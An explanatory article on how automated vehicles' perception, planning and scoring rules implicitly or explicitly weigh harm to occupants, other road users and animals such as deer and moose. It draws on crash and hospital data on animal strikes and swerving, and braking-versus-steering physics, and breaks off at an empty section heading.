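# How automated vehicles should weigh harm to occupants, other people and animals when avoiding a collision

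## How a driving system comes to rank harms

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving in given conditions, with no human supervising. Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix use one. These vehicles still crash, and Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, argued that they occasionally would even if every sensor and algorithm worked perfectly. He also pointed out that a road vehicle, unlike a train or an aircraft, can often compare several ways of crashing and pick the least damaging. That choice requires some view of what counts as damage, and so of how much risk to put on the people in the car, the people outside it and any animal in the road.

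Suppose a car is travelling at 65 miles per hour on a two-lane road at dusk, and a deer is standing in its lane 150 feet ahead. Trees line the right shoulder, and another car is coming the other way. If the car immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it will still hit the deer at about 32 miles per hour. It could instead steer right and risk hitting a tree, steer left and risk hitting the other car, or continue without braking or steering.

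A collision can harm the occupants, people outside the car (here the ones in the oncoming car, elsewhere pedestrians and cyclists), animals, and property such as the car itself or a fence. An impact that kills the deer may also injure the occupants and will dent the car, so avoiding the animal can protect people too. According to *Animal Interaction with Autonomous Mobility Systems* (2025), Germany's ethics code for automated driving instructs programmers to accept damage to animals or property where that prevents injury to people. This is a form of the human-first rule, under which no amount of harm to animals or property can outweigh harm to a person. The rule does not settle how to rank the occupants against the people in the other car.

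### From sensing to action

Engineers have usually split driving into steps. The system detects objects, classifies them, predicts where they will go, generates candidate trajectories for the car, scores the candidates and carries out the best one, then repeats the process a fraction of a second later. Only the scoring looks like a moral calculation, but the earlier steps have already determined a good part of the ranking.

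A driving system must detect an animal before it can weigh harm to it, and detectors do badly with animals partly because animals seldom appear in the recordings used for training. *SearchAD* (2026), a dataset of rare objects on the road, includes pets because they are common in daily life yet appear in very few driving frames. *nuScenes* (2020), a collection of driving recordings for training and comparing detectors, has an "animal" label, but its detection and tracking tasks map that label to "void", as they do debris, so a detector gains nothing there by finding a dog. Range can also be a problem. The training images in *Real-time Deer Detection and Warning in Connected Vehicles via Thermal Sensing* (2025) show deer 10 to 150 feet away, 70 percent of them within 60 feet, a distance a car covers in about 0.6 seconds at 65 miles per hour. Other sensors may well reach further. If the detector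 misses an animal because it is too small or too far away, the animal adds nothing to the harm the system calculates for any trajectory, which has the same effect as setting the value of its life at zero.

If the detector does find the deer, the system must then label it. nuPlan (2023) is a benchmark for comparing trajectory planners, the part of a driving system that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Its data come from about 1,300 hours of driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Tactics2D's *NuPlan*, a documentation page for driving-simulation software, lists the benchmark's labels. People, bicycles and vehicles each have their own, while "generic_object" covers "Animals, debris, pushable/pullable objects, permanent poles". A deer therefore gets the same label as a cardboard box before anyone has considered the harm of hitting either.

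At least one deployed system has also ranked objects at this early stage. On May 21, 2024, a Waymo car with no passengers hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that together made such a crash possible. One was that the perception system had "assigned a low damage score to the object", so the planner never had a correct score to use. Waymo did not define the term, but it seems to mean an estimate of how much a collision with the object would matter, made before the planner compared any manoeuvres. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo fixed the fault with new software and new maps.

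A driving system classifies an object before predicting its movement, so classification mistakes carry over into its predictions. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten et al., 2023) describes a planner whose early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition. The planner forecasts the movement of vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles, but keeps static objects, including generic ones, at their current positions on its map. It would therefore forecast that a deer labelled as a generic object will stay put, even while the deer walks across the lane.

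The planner then chooses from a set of candidate trajectories, and leaving some out can amount to ranking harms. Dauner and colleagues give their planner 15 candidates, which follow the centre of the lane or a line one metre to either side, each at five target speeds. None is a real swerve, so no setting of the weights could produce one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FlowR2A*, use 8,192 four-second trajectories that they distilled from 700,000 recorded ones, but these include evasive manoeuvres only to the extent that the recordings did.

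### Scoring the candidates

A cost function is the formula by which a planner scores candidate trajectories; the lowest score wins. The part that deals with harm rests on two quantities. Expected harm is the probability of each collision multiplied by its severity, added up over everyone affected. A harm weight says how much one kind of harm counts against another, for example an animal's death against a human death. Put together, for a trajectory T:

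cost(T) = sum over all parties of (harm weight × probability of collision × severity) + cost of delay + cost of discomfort

With every harm weight set to 1, the sum is plain expected harm. If the deer's weight is raised far enough, the total for staying in the lane exceeds the total for moving onto the shoulder. The weight at which the two totals are equal is the break-even weight. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner on this idea. They define risk as collision probability times harm and measure harm from 0, for a collision that hurts no human, to 1. They deliberately left out property damage because they think personal injury must take clear priority. The formula also has no term for animals, so the deer's death by itself adds nothing to the risk.

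nuPlan's scoring works with multipliers in place of probabilities, and the highest score wins, but it can be run on the same scene. A collision that is the car's fault multiplies the whole score by 0 if it involves a vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. If it involves a generic object, Dauner and colleagues explain, the multiplier is 0.5. Leaving the mapped road surface by more than 0.3 metres gives 0. So does driving more than 6 metres against the traffic within one second, and at 65 miles per hour a car covers that in a fifth of a second. Steering for the trees scores 0, steering into the oncoming lane scores 0, and hitting the deer scores half of whatever the car earns for progress, comfort and the rest. The scoring therefore favours staying in the lane. Many people would agree with that answer, though it falls out of rules about traffic cones and lane markings. The benchmark's authors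 did not have to take any view about deer.

The rule is still in use. Two recent planners, *iPad* (2025) and *DriveWLA* (2026), report results on NAVSIM, a newer benchmark with the same collision values of 0, 0.5 and 1. Its basic formula is short:

score = collision multiplier × road-surface multiplier × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Every entry runs from 0 to 1. If the deer again counts as an object, a car that drives into it at full speed loses the time-to-collision points and keeps the others, which gives 0.5 × 7/12, or about 0.29. A car that brakes hard and hits it at half the speed scores at most 0.5 × 5/12, or about 0.21, because emergency braking also breaks the comfort limits. The formula has no term for how hard the impact is. As far as is known, nobody sells a car that drives by this formula alone, and researchers intend it for evaluating planners. But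 they also train planners on it, as *iPad* does, so its gaps can affect how a planner drives.

NAVSIM's formula includes a term for occupants' comfort but none for their injuries, which count only indirectly, through the penalties for collisions and for leaving the road.

The last step, acting, can override the earlier steps. In the planner that Dauner and colleagues describe, emergency braking replaces even the best candidate if that candidate would lead to a collision within two seconds. The deer is about 1.6 seconds away, so a car using this planner would brake in a straight line regardless of the weights, unless a one-metre shift within the lane is enough to miss the deer.

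### Explicit and implicit weightings

Some harm weights are explicit. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes simulated drivers that learn by trial and error from a reward with three parts: plus 1 for reaching the destination, minus 0.75 for a collision and minus 0.75 for leaving the road. Hitting another road user therefore counts the same as running off the road, and an agent that collides once and still arrives scores plus 0.25, more than one that never sets off. These numbers are harm weights, although the designers set them to get competent agents for a simulator and it would be unfair to read a moral theory into them.

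Every moving vehicle has an implicit harm weighting, which is the weight its behaviour gives to each harm, whether or not anyone wrote it down. *Social Impact*, part of an artificial intelligence textbook on artint.info, states that when every option is bad, designers have to decide "either explicitly or implicitly" what the agent should do. Leaving animals out of the formula is one such decision.

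The implicit kind matters most in systems that learn end to end, where one neural network turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, described such a network in the talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). It no longer has a separate step for recognising vehicles or road edges. Tesla gave up the modular design partly because, in his words, "codifying human values is really difficult". His main example was a puddle on a two-way road. A driver who can see that the oncoming lane is empty goes around it, but an engineer who writes a cost function to do the same must first state how bad a puddle is compared with a few seconds on the wrong side of the road. He also showed one car waiting for the last of some chickens to cross, although there was no risk of collision, and another reversing and going around geese that were standing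 still. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a follow-up post in which he called such cases "mini-trolley problems" and wrote that robots trained on human data learn values "aligned with what humans value".

I would accept the puddle argument, if it were mine to accept; the claim about values is weaker.

The puddle shows that some trade-offs are hard to write down, but not that the ones a network learns are good. Tesla picked the clips, and in the ones with birds, waiting took a few seconds, which tells us little about a deer at 65 miles per hour. Recordings of human drivers also include bad driving, such as speeding or swerving for a squirrel. Tesla chooses which recordings the network learns from, using automatic triggers to pull rare events out of the fleet's driving, so its staff influence how the network weighs harms without setting a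 number. If someone ran the network through the deer scene a thousand times, varying the gap and the oncoming traffic, the pattern of braking and swerving would correspond to some weight on the deer, even though no line of code states it.

Many research systems fall between the two kinds. Li and colleagues simulate all 8,192 candidate trajectories in every training scene, score each one on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort, and train a network to produce trajectories that score well. The weights are explicit in the scoring but implicit in the trained network. Li and colleagues found a single overall score too coarse for training, because a zero could mean either that the car had hit someone or that it had not moved.

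### Small risks in ordinary driving

Choices between certain deaths are rare. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interviewee says that companies would describe their work as programming vehicles to be safe, not really as programming trolley problems, the thought experiments in which someone must choose who dies. That can be true while *The Folly of Trolleys*, from Brookings, is also right that the trolley framing draws attention away from the objectives engineers choose and the trade-offs that follow. Even in the deer scene, no outcome is certain, since the deer may bolt, the oncoming driver may brake and the car may stop on the shoulder short of the trees. Geisslinger and colleagues treat the dilemma as a limiting case of risk management and note that a car that accepted no risk could not drive.

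Overtaking a cyclist is a more typical case. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) simulated a car stuck behind a cyclist doing 5 kilometres per hour on a road whose markings forbid overtaking. They scored four trajectories from the perspectives of a policymaker who wants the law kept, a driver who wants to make progress, and a cyclist who wants space and no car following closely. With equal weights, overtaking with a small gap scored best and staying behind scored worst, but other weights changed which trajectory scored best. The simulation shows that the choice of weights can decide a routine manoeuvre even when nobody's life is at risk. It doesn't show how a car should pass a cyclist, because the result depends on scoring curves that the researchers chose.

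Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, estimated the size of such shifts in 683 simulated scenarios of turning, merging and highway driving. They had the planner minimise the car's own risk, everyone else's, or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. Minimising only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it raised the car's own risk so much. The percentages may not carry over to real streets, because the other vehicles in the simulations did not react to the car and the risk was modelled, not counted from injuries. The direction is plausible, since routine choices such as turning slightly later or leaving a wider berth move a little risk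 from one party to another.

The deer scene also has a moment like that, before the deer is in view. At 56 miles per hour instead of 65, the same braking from 150 feet would have stopped the car just short of the animal. Driving at the lower speed adds about nine seconds a mile. A planner that slows down beside woods at dusk lengthens the trip to reduce a small chance of killing a deer and a smaller chance of injuring a passenger, while one that keeps to 65 saves the time and leaves both risks higher.

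## What crash and hospital records show about hitting animals and swerving

To score the deer scene, a planner needs estimates of how often people get hurt when a car hits a deer, how often they get hurt when it steers away, and how often the deer dies. Police, hospitals and insurers have kept records of what happens when human drivers hit animals or swerve to avoid them. Those records are fairly good on animal strikes, which are crashes in which a vehicle hits an animal, but poor on swerve crashes, which result from steering to avoid something, whether or not the vehicle then hits it.

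### People, claims and carcasses

In 2024, 210 people died in US crashes that began with a vehicle hitting an animal, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). That was about one in 190 of the year's 39,254 road deaths. IIHS, a research body funded by car insurers, took the count from the federal government's file on fatal crashes. Yearly deaths in these animal crashes rose from 89 in 1975 to 212 in 2003 and have since varied between 164 and 234 with no clear trend.

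Collisions with animals are far more common than deaths from them. The insurer State Farm estimated that US drivers made 1.7 million claims for animal collisions between July 2024 and June 2025, according to CarPro's *State Farm: Worst States For Animal Collisions* (2025). That figure somewhat overstates the number of collisions because State Farm's claims data include rodents that chewed through wires, as a footnote to its own release explains. Police hear of far fewer cases. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, the research arm of the US motoring club AAA, announced a new national study in *Crashes Involving Animals* (2026) and published the results in October 2026. Potter's *Animals Are Involved In More Than 350,000 Crashes A Year* gives yearly averages of 353,800 police-reported crashes, 49,725 injuries and 277 deaths for 2020 through 2024.

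Most people in animal crashes are not hurt. In New Mexico between 2016 and 2020, 92 percent had no apparent injury and about two a year died, according to the New Mexico Department of Transportation.

The animals fare worse, though no US agency seems to publish the share that die. Michigan Public (2025) reports only that a struck deer is often severely injured or killed. *Patterns in deer-related traffic injuries over a decade* (Smoot, Zielinski and colleagues, 2010) gives figures that allow an estimate. From 1997 to 2006, Minnesota recorded 45,421 deer crashes, and its natural resources department removed 98,054 deer carcasses from the roads. The paper also cites phone surveys which found that police hear of only about half of animal crashes. Doubling the recorded crashes gives roughly 91,000, slightly fewer than the carcasses, which suggests that nearly every deer hit by a car dies. Both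 inputs are rough, and the carcass count leaves out deer that died in the woods.

Over the same period 37 people died in Minnesota's deer crashes, one for about every 2,650 carcasses. If a deer's death counted 1/2,650 as much as a person's, deer and human deaths would add equally to the total harm. At any larger weight, deer would account for most of the harm from deaths in these crashes. The ratio depends heavily on the animal. *Trends and Characteristics of Human Casualties in Wildlife–Vehicle Accidents in Lithuania, 2002–2022* (Balčiauskas, Kučas and Balčiauskienė, 2024) cites an estimate of 223 million wildlife collisions and about 300 human deaths a year in Europe, or some 740,000 collisions per death, but that estimate includes birds and small mammals that seldom endanger anyone in a car.

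### Deaths that the official count leaves out

For every fatal crash, the federal file lists a first harmful event, the first to cause injury or damage, and a most harmful event, the one that caused the worst injury or damage. IIHS's figure of 210 includes a death only if the first harmful event was a collision with an animal.

In the deer scene, if the car hits the deer, runs onto the shoulder and strikes a tree, killing a passenger, the death is one of the 210. If the car instead steers right, misses the deer and strikes the same tree, killing the passenger, the first harmful event is hitting the tree, so IIHS leaves the death out of its animal total. The death then appears only among the 7,979 in 2024 for which hitting a fixed object was the most harmful event (3,456 of them against trees), and the published figures no longer show that a deer was involved. The 210 therefore leaves out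 deaths in vehicles that swerved and missed the animal, though it presumably includes some in vehicles that swerved too late.

The strike itself was the most harmful event in 133 of the 210 deaths in crashes that began with a strike. In the other 77, more than a third of the total, the most harmful event was a rollover (26), a collision with a fixed object (16), a collision with another vehicle (16), a fire (2) or something in a miscellaneous category (17).

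The new AAA study gives a rough idea of how many swerve deaths the rule excludes, because the foundation set out to count crashes that followed an attempt to avoid an animal as well as strikes. Its average was 277 deaths a year, against IIHS's 200 for the same five years. If swerving explains the whole difference, nearly 80 people a year die that way, a little over a quarter of the total. The foundation's earlier estimate for 2017 was 300 deaths, against IIHS's 212. The gap is smaller in older figures. Conn, Dellinger and Annest (2004), in *Nonfatal motor-vehicle animal crash-related injuries*, a report for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), estimated about 200 deaths a year, including drivers who ran off the road while avoiding an animal. IIHS's strike-only numbers for 2000, 2001 and 2002 were 150, 177 and 170.

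These differences could have other causes, such as crashes in which a vehicle hit something else before it hit the animal. They could also be too small, because police may never learn that a driver who died alone had swerved to avoid an animal. If one in a hundred of the fixed-object deaths in 2024 involved an unrecorded swerve of this kind, that would add another 80. Balčiauskas and colleagues cite a much higher US estimate, of more than 440 deaths a year in wildlife collisions, so published totals that appear to measure the same thing differ by a factor of two.

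Some states have tried to record evasive action directly. For its report on deer crashes in 2004, the Missouri State Highway Patrol searched the federal file for fatal crashes in which an evasive manoeuvre played a part and the vehicle never touched a deer. It could not do the same for nonfatal crashes because the state's database did not identify crashes of this kind. The federal study *Investigation of Crashes with Animals* notes that Michigan's crash form has a tag for crashes that are "deer involved" or "deer associated". The tag seems to allow for crashes that a deer caused without being hit, but it doesn't show whether the driver braked, steered or did both. New Jersey's records, which AAA's regional club used for the comparison below, are more useful.

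### Three studies of injured people

Three studies looked at people who got hurt and at what their drivers had done. They give very different answers.

Conn and colleagues used records from a national sample of hospital emergency departments to estimate that, in 2001 and 2002, 26,647 vehicle occupants a year needed emergency treatment for nonfatal injuries after an encounter with an animal, usually a deer. In the Bangor Daily News story *CDC: Animals cause over 26,000 roadway injuries a year*, Dellinger said that half of them were hurt by hitting the animal and half by swerving to avoid it. She added that the CDC could not say whether braking or swerving was better.

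Smoot and colleagues reviewed the records of 157 consecutive patients from deer crashes at the Mayo Clinic's trauma centre in Rochester, Minnesota, between 1997 and 2006. Of the 85 who had been in cars, 64 (75 percent) came from swerve crashes and 21 from direct hits. The researchers had expected injury severity to depend on whether the driver swerved, but they found no difference among car occupants. The median Injury Severity Score, a scale from 0 to 75 that combines the worst injuries in different parts of the body, was 5 in both groups, and the researchers defined severe trauma as a score above 15.

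Everyone in the sample had gone to a trauma centre, so the equal scores show only that people hurt in swerve crashes are injured about as badly as people hurt in strikes. They don't measure how many drivers swerved, or hit a deer, and went home unhurt.

Balčiauskas and colleagues report that police in Lithuania registered 45,653 wildlife accidents from 2002 to 2022, which killed 22 people and injured 452. All 21 fatal crashes began with the vehicle hitting the animal, though in 8 of them something else followed, such as a rollover or a collision with a tree. Of the 356 injury crashes they list, 332 (93 percent) began with a hit, 10 with a failure to brake in time and 4 (about 1 percent) with an unsuccessful swerve.

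Swerving accounts for 75 percent of the injured people in one study, about half in another and about 1 percent of the injury crashes in the third. Drivers' habits can't plausibly differ that much between Minnesota and Lithuania, so most of the gap must come from how the studies produced their figures.

The animals involved are part of the reason. Moose caused 47 percent of the Lithuanian injury crashes, and hitting a moose is much more likely to injure someone than hitting a deer, which raises the share of injury crashes that are strikes. But this can't be the main reason, because even if all four failed swerves involved other animals, they would make up only about 2 percent of the roughly 190 injury crashes without a moose.

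Reporting rules probably matter more. Police who find a car in a ditch beside a dead moose will record a wildlife accident, but if no animal is in sight, they will do so only if they believe the driver. Balčiauskas and colleagues suspect that an earlier analysis of Lithuanian road deaths counted wildlife accidents under "unexpected obstacles" and "other". Hospital records presumably rely more on what the patient or ambulance crew described, so they can still mention a deer that ran off unharmed.

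Some of the 64 swerves may never have involved a deer, though there is no way to tell how many. Of the 85 car patients at the Mayo Clinic, 23 tested positive for alcohol, and a driver who ran off the road drunk has a reason to mention a deer that nobody else saw.

### The missing denominator

All three studies also start from people who got hurt, and none counts the drivers who met an animal and drove on. Better classification would not fix this. Smoot and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked "an accurate denominator for comparison". Without one, a large share of swervers among the patients could mean that swerving is dangerous, or only that it is common.

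Suppose that 10,000 drivers each meet a deer, that 100 of them end up in hospital, and that 75 of the 100 had swerved, as at the Mayo Clinic. If 20 percent of all the drivers swerve, the 75 patients come from 2,000 swervers (3.75 percent) and the other 25 come from 8,000 drivers who did not swerve (0.31 percent). Swerving then carries 12 times the risk of injury. If 49 percent of drivers swerve, the 75 come from 4,900 and the 25 from 5,100, and the risk is only about 3 times as high. If 75 percent swerve, the two risks are equal, and if 90 percent do, swerving is the safer choice by a factor of three. The general formula is:

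relative risk of swerving = (patients who swerved ÷ patients who did not) × (share of drivers who do not swerve ÷ share who do)

The hospital supplies the first bracket. Nobody has measured the second.

Applying the same formula to the other studies shows that little can be concluded from any of them. In the table, a value above 1 means swerving is more dangerous than not swerving.

| Study | People or crashes | Linked to swerving | Relative risk if 20% of drivers swerve | Relative risk if 49% swerve |
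|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoot and colleagues, cars | 85 patients, one trauma centre, 1997–2006 | 75% | 12 | 3 |
| Conn and colleagues | about 26,647 US emergency patients a year, 2001–02 | about half | 4 | 1 |
| Smoot and colleagues, motorcycles and all-terrain vehicles | 72 patients, same centre | 8% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Balčiauskas and colleagues | 356 injury crashes in police records, 2002–22 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

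Under the same assumption about how many drivers swerve, the results range from swerving being 12 times as dangerous to 20 times as safe. They are estimates of different quantities, so averaging them would be meaningless.

Even the Mayo figures of 12 and 3 are not very reliable. With only 85 patients, sampling error alone could put the true share of swervers anywhere from about 65 to 83 percent, which would change the 12 to somewhere between roughly 7 and 20. The assumed shares are a bigger problem, because the evidence on how many drivers swerve comes largely from surveys of what people say they would do, which may differ from what they do in a second and a half.

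The two groups of drivers also faced different situations. Some of those who stayed in their lane had plenty of room and stopped, while some of those who swerved did so because the deer was already too close for braking to work. The formula would therefore attribute to swerving some danger that existed before the driver steered. The patients were not typical drivers either, since 47 percent of the car patients had not worn a seat belt. "Swerved" also covers everything from a hard pull on the wheel in the dark to a move into an empty lane, although drivers who make the second kind of move seldom end up in a trauma centre.

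A fleet of automated vehicles could supply the missing number, because the vehicles' sensors register the deer that walk away as well as the deer they hit. Unlike a hospital, a company with enough rural mileage could count every encounter, sort them by distance and speed, and see what followed from each manoeuvre.

### How often a swerve has to go wrong

New Jersey's crash data come closer to what a planner needs because they start from crashes rather than patients. Potter reports that AAA Northeast, a regional AAA club, found in these data that 4.5 percent of drivers who hit a deer were injured, compared with 27 percent of drivers who swerved and hit another vehicle or a fixed object. The 4.5 percent rate seems about right for deer. Croce (2025), in *AAA: Deer more likely to run into traffic during mating season*, gives another AAA Northeast count of over 7,500 crashes with live animals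 in the previous year, of which 400, or about 5 percent, involved injuries.

The 27 percent applies only to swerves that ended in a crash, so it doesn't show that swerving is six times as dangerous as hitting the deer. Drivers who steered around the deer and carried on are in neither group.

The two rates do make it possible to work out how often a swerve would have to end in a crash for the two choices to be equally dangerous. Call that probability q, and assume that staying in the lane means a certain hit:

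injury risk if the car stays in its lane = 0.045

injury risk if it swerves = 0.27 × q

The two risks are equal when q is 0.045 / 0.27, or one in six. Swerving is safer for the driver than hitting the deer only if fewer than one in six swerves would end against a tree or another car.

This threshold is a better guide than either injury rate alone because q varies so much with the road. The deer scene has trees on one side and an oncoming car on the other, so a hard swerve at 65 miles per hour surely goes wrong more than one time in six. On a straight, dry, empty road with three lanes in each direction, q might be close to zero, and moving over would be better for both the occupants and the deer. Potter notes that Wisconsin's transportation department tells drivers to brake firmly and stay in their lane, and in Croce's report AAA Northeast's spokesman advises braking gently and hitting the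 animal. That is sensible advice for people, who rarely have time to check the next lane and often overcorrect. An automated driving system that tracks the vehicles around it can estimate q at that moment, but under a fixed rule against swerving it would not use the estimate.

Counting harm to the deer would raise the threshold. Suppose the designers count a deer's death as one hundredth of an average driver injury, and assume that the deer dies if the car stays in its lane and survives if it swerves. The expected harm of staying then rises from 0.045 to 0.055, and the threshold rises from 17 percent to 20 percent. The weight affects the decision only if q falls between those two numbers, and in most real situations it will be well outside them. A weight of one twentieth of an injury would raise the threshold to 35 percent, so the car would accept roughly twice the crash risk that it would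 if the deer were given no weight.

The one-in-six threshold is rough. If police hear of only half of all animal strikes, and the unreported half hurt nobody, the true injury rate for a strike is nearer 2 percent and the threshold falls to about one in twelve. Unreported swerve crashes would raise the threshold. The injury rates cover only drivers, leaving out passengers and anyone in a vehicle that the swerving car hits. Including those people would lower the threshold, probably substantially on a two-lane road, where the other vehicle is likely to be coming head-on. The figures also do not separate cars that hit a deer at 60 miles per hour from those that have braked to 30.

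### Moose, camels and squirrels

All of this applies to animals about the size of a deer. Moose are more dangerous to hit because they are heavy and tall. A car usually strikes a moose in the legs, and the body then rolls onto the hood and often collapses the windshield and roof, as Pelletier and Rey (2006) describe in *Injuries from Motor-Vehicle Collisions with Moose*, a CDC report on Maine. They counted 22,516 animal collisions there from 2000 to 2004. Moose were involved in 15 percent of them but accounted for half of the 1,600 injuries and 14 of the 17 deaths. There were about 24 injuries for every 100 moose collisions and about 4 for every 100 collisions with other animals, nearly all of them deer. There was about one death for every 240 moose collisions and one for every 6,400 collisions with other animals.

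Among drivers who hit a moose, 38 percent of those in cars were injured, compared with 10 percent of those in larger vehicles such as SUVs, vans and trucks.

For someone in an ordinary car, that 38 percent is higher than the 27 percent for New Jersey drivers who swerved and crashed. The comparison is rough, because Maine's moose collisions happen mostly at night and New Jersey's swerve crashes happen on other roads at other speeds. Taken literally, it means a car driver would do better to swerve even if a crash were certain. This shows why the AAA study, as Potter reports, limits its guidance against swerving to deer-sized animals and excludes moose, elk and bison. For a truck driver, with an injury rate of 10 percent, the same arithmetic favours swerving only up to a crash risk of a bit over one in three. The better response to the same moose can therefore differ between a sedan and a truck.

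The Lithuanian data show a similar pattern. Moose there weigh about 12 times as much as roe deer. Police recorded 2,708 collisions with moose, of which 170 injured someone, and 29,256 with roe deer, of which 49 did. If those counts cover the same years, a moose collision was almost 40 times as likely to cause an injury. The number of people hurt in each injury crash also closely tracked the animal's body mass, rising from about 1.04 for roe deer to 1.75 for European bison.

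Camels seem to be even more dangerous to hit. Zawad, Almannaa and Alkahtani (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing fatalities and injuries in animal-vehicle crashes*, analysed 1,403 crashes on Saudi Arabian roads between 2016 and 2021, 88 percent of them with camels. Eleven percent of the crashes killed someone, and another 40 percent injured someone. These rates are probably somewhat too high because harmless collisions on desert highways may go unreported, but under-reporting would have to be enormous for the true rates to be as low as those for deer.

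Hitting a squirrel almost never hurts anyone in a car. Protecting the occupants therefore justifies practically no risk from swerving, and only giving weight to the squirrel's own life could justify taking any. Some small animals do cause injuries, however. Dogs were involved in 18 of 58 injury crashes on Lithuanian city streets, more than any other species, though some of those crashes may have involved people on bicycles, scooters or motorcycles.

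The weight a planner gives to harming an animal therefore matters more for small animals than for large ones. The occupants' safety is reason enough to avoid a moose, so a planner would behave much the same whether it gave the moose no value or a great deal. Their safety gives no reason to swerve for a squirrel, so that decision depends entirely on the weight given to the squirrel. Deer are somewhere in between. A planner that works from nuPlan's labels can't tell these animals apart because the labels put every animal in the same class as debris, and treating a moose like debris would endanger the people in the car.

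### Motorcyclists and people in other cars

Motorcyclists make up nearly half of the people killed in US animal crashes, according to Potter's account of the AAA study. Moses (2026), in *AAA research finds drivers account for half of all animal-related crash deaths*, reports that drivers make up nearly half. The reports do not make clear whether the study counts drivers and motorcyclists separately. If it does, passengers and everyone else account for only a small share of the deaths.

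More than 40 percent of animal crashes happen between September and December, when deer breed, but deaths from these crashes peaked between July and September in 2024. This is probably because motorcyclists ride more in summer. At the Mayo Clinic, 44 of the 72 patients who had been on motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles were hurt in summer, compared with 25 of the 85 who had been in cars.

Those 72 patients had worse injuries than the people who had been in cars, with a median severity score of 14 against 5. Of the 72, 66 had hit the deer and only 6 had swerved. Smoot and colleagues suspect that swerving may work well on a motorcycle, and the table above is consistent with that, but they say they can't show it with their data. The six who swerved had worse spinal injuries than the riders who hit the deer, but six people are too few to support advice for or against swerving.

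The national death toll from crashes with animals overstates the danger to occupants of an automated car because it includes motorcyclists. If half of the 277 people killed each year are motorcyclists, roughly 140 deaths remain for all other vehicles. That is about one death for every 2,500 police-reported crashes with animals, and the rate would be lower if unreported crashes were counted.

Staying in the lane can also hurt people in other vehicles. *Characteristics of vehicle-animal crashes in which vehicle occupants are killed* (Williams and Wells, 2005) examines police reports on 147 fatal animal crashes in nine states from 2000 to 2002. Four in five involved a single vehicle. A table from the study, published by The Auto Channel (2004), lists the others. In 14 crashes, a vehicle struck an animal, which then went through the windshield of an oncoming vehicle. In 12, a vehicle struck an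 animal and then collided with another vehicle. In 3, a second vehicle hit the same animal and left the road or overturned.

These crashes are rare, and 14 cases over three years in nine states do not give a usable rate. They still matter for the deer scene because another car is coming the other way. Hitting the deer puts a little of the risk on that car's driver, who had no part in the choice. A cost function that includes the oncoming car only when a trajectory crosses the centre line would omit that risk.

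## Experiments on braking and steering

At low speed, a driver who meets a deer has no reason to swerve, because the car can stop in less distance than it needs to steer around the animal. At highway speed, steering around the animal takes less distance than stopping.

### The room needed to stop and to sidestep

A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/2a, so doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. Moving sideways by a distance d at a sideways acceleration s takes a time √(2d/s), whatever the car's forward speed. The car travels forward v × √(2d/s) in that time, so doubling the speed only doubles the forward distance it needs to swerve.

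Suppose the car can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 5 m/s², and that a 2-metre sidestep clears the animal. With v in metres per second:

braking distance = v² / 16

steering distance = 0.89 × v

Braking and steering need the same distance at about 51 km/h (32 mph), and above that speed steering needs less. At 65 mph the car needs 53 metres (173 feet) to stop and 26 metres (85 feet) to swerve past an obstacle. The deer in our scene is 150 feet away, so the car can't stop in time but could steer around it if there were clear space beside it.

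This leaves out the distance the car needs to stop moving sideways. After swerving 2 metres, it is still moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s, and cancelling that at the same 5 m/s² takes another 2 metres. The car ends up 4 metres to the side of where it started, more than the width of a typical lane. A driver who corrects too late leaves the road, and one who corrects too hard may spin.

A failed swerve is also worse than a failed stop, because steering barely slows the car. In the deer scene, the braking car hits the deer at 32 mph, while a car that loses control could hit a tree at nearly 65 mph, with about four times the energy. A tree also doesn't give way, whereas hitting even a moose typically changes a car's speed by only 8 to 15 km/h, according to *Fatal Car to Moose Collisions* by Ydenius, Kullgren and colleagues.

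They also list how hard a car can brake on different surfaces. The table gives the results of the same calculation for their figures, assuming that sideways grip falls in proportion to braking.

| Surface | Braking | Room to stop from 90 km/h | Room to sidestep 2 m at 90 km/h | Speed above which steering needs less room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 g | 35 m | 21 m | 54 km/h |
| Wet | 0.7 g | 46 m | 24 m | 48 km/h |
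| Snow | 0.35 g | 91 m | 34 m | 34 km/h |
| Ice | 0.25 g | 127 m | 40 m | 29 km/h |

By this measure, steering looks best on ice, where a driver is also most likely to lose control. A planner that compared only distances would therefore swerve most readily on the most slippery roads.

Whether a car can steer around an animal also depends on which way the animal is moving. Ydenius and colleagues assume that a moose crosses at 15 km/h, so it moves 3.7 metres in the time the car needs for its sidestep. If the car steers behind the moose, it can clear the animal in about 0.4 seconds. If it steers the way the moose is heading, it needs about 2.1 seconds and more than 10 metres of room to the side, which few roads have. Steering therefore works only if the driver or the planner predicts the animal's direction correctly, and a planner that treats animals as stationary objects can't do that.

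### What drivers do when an animal appears

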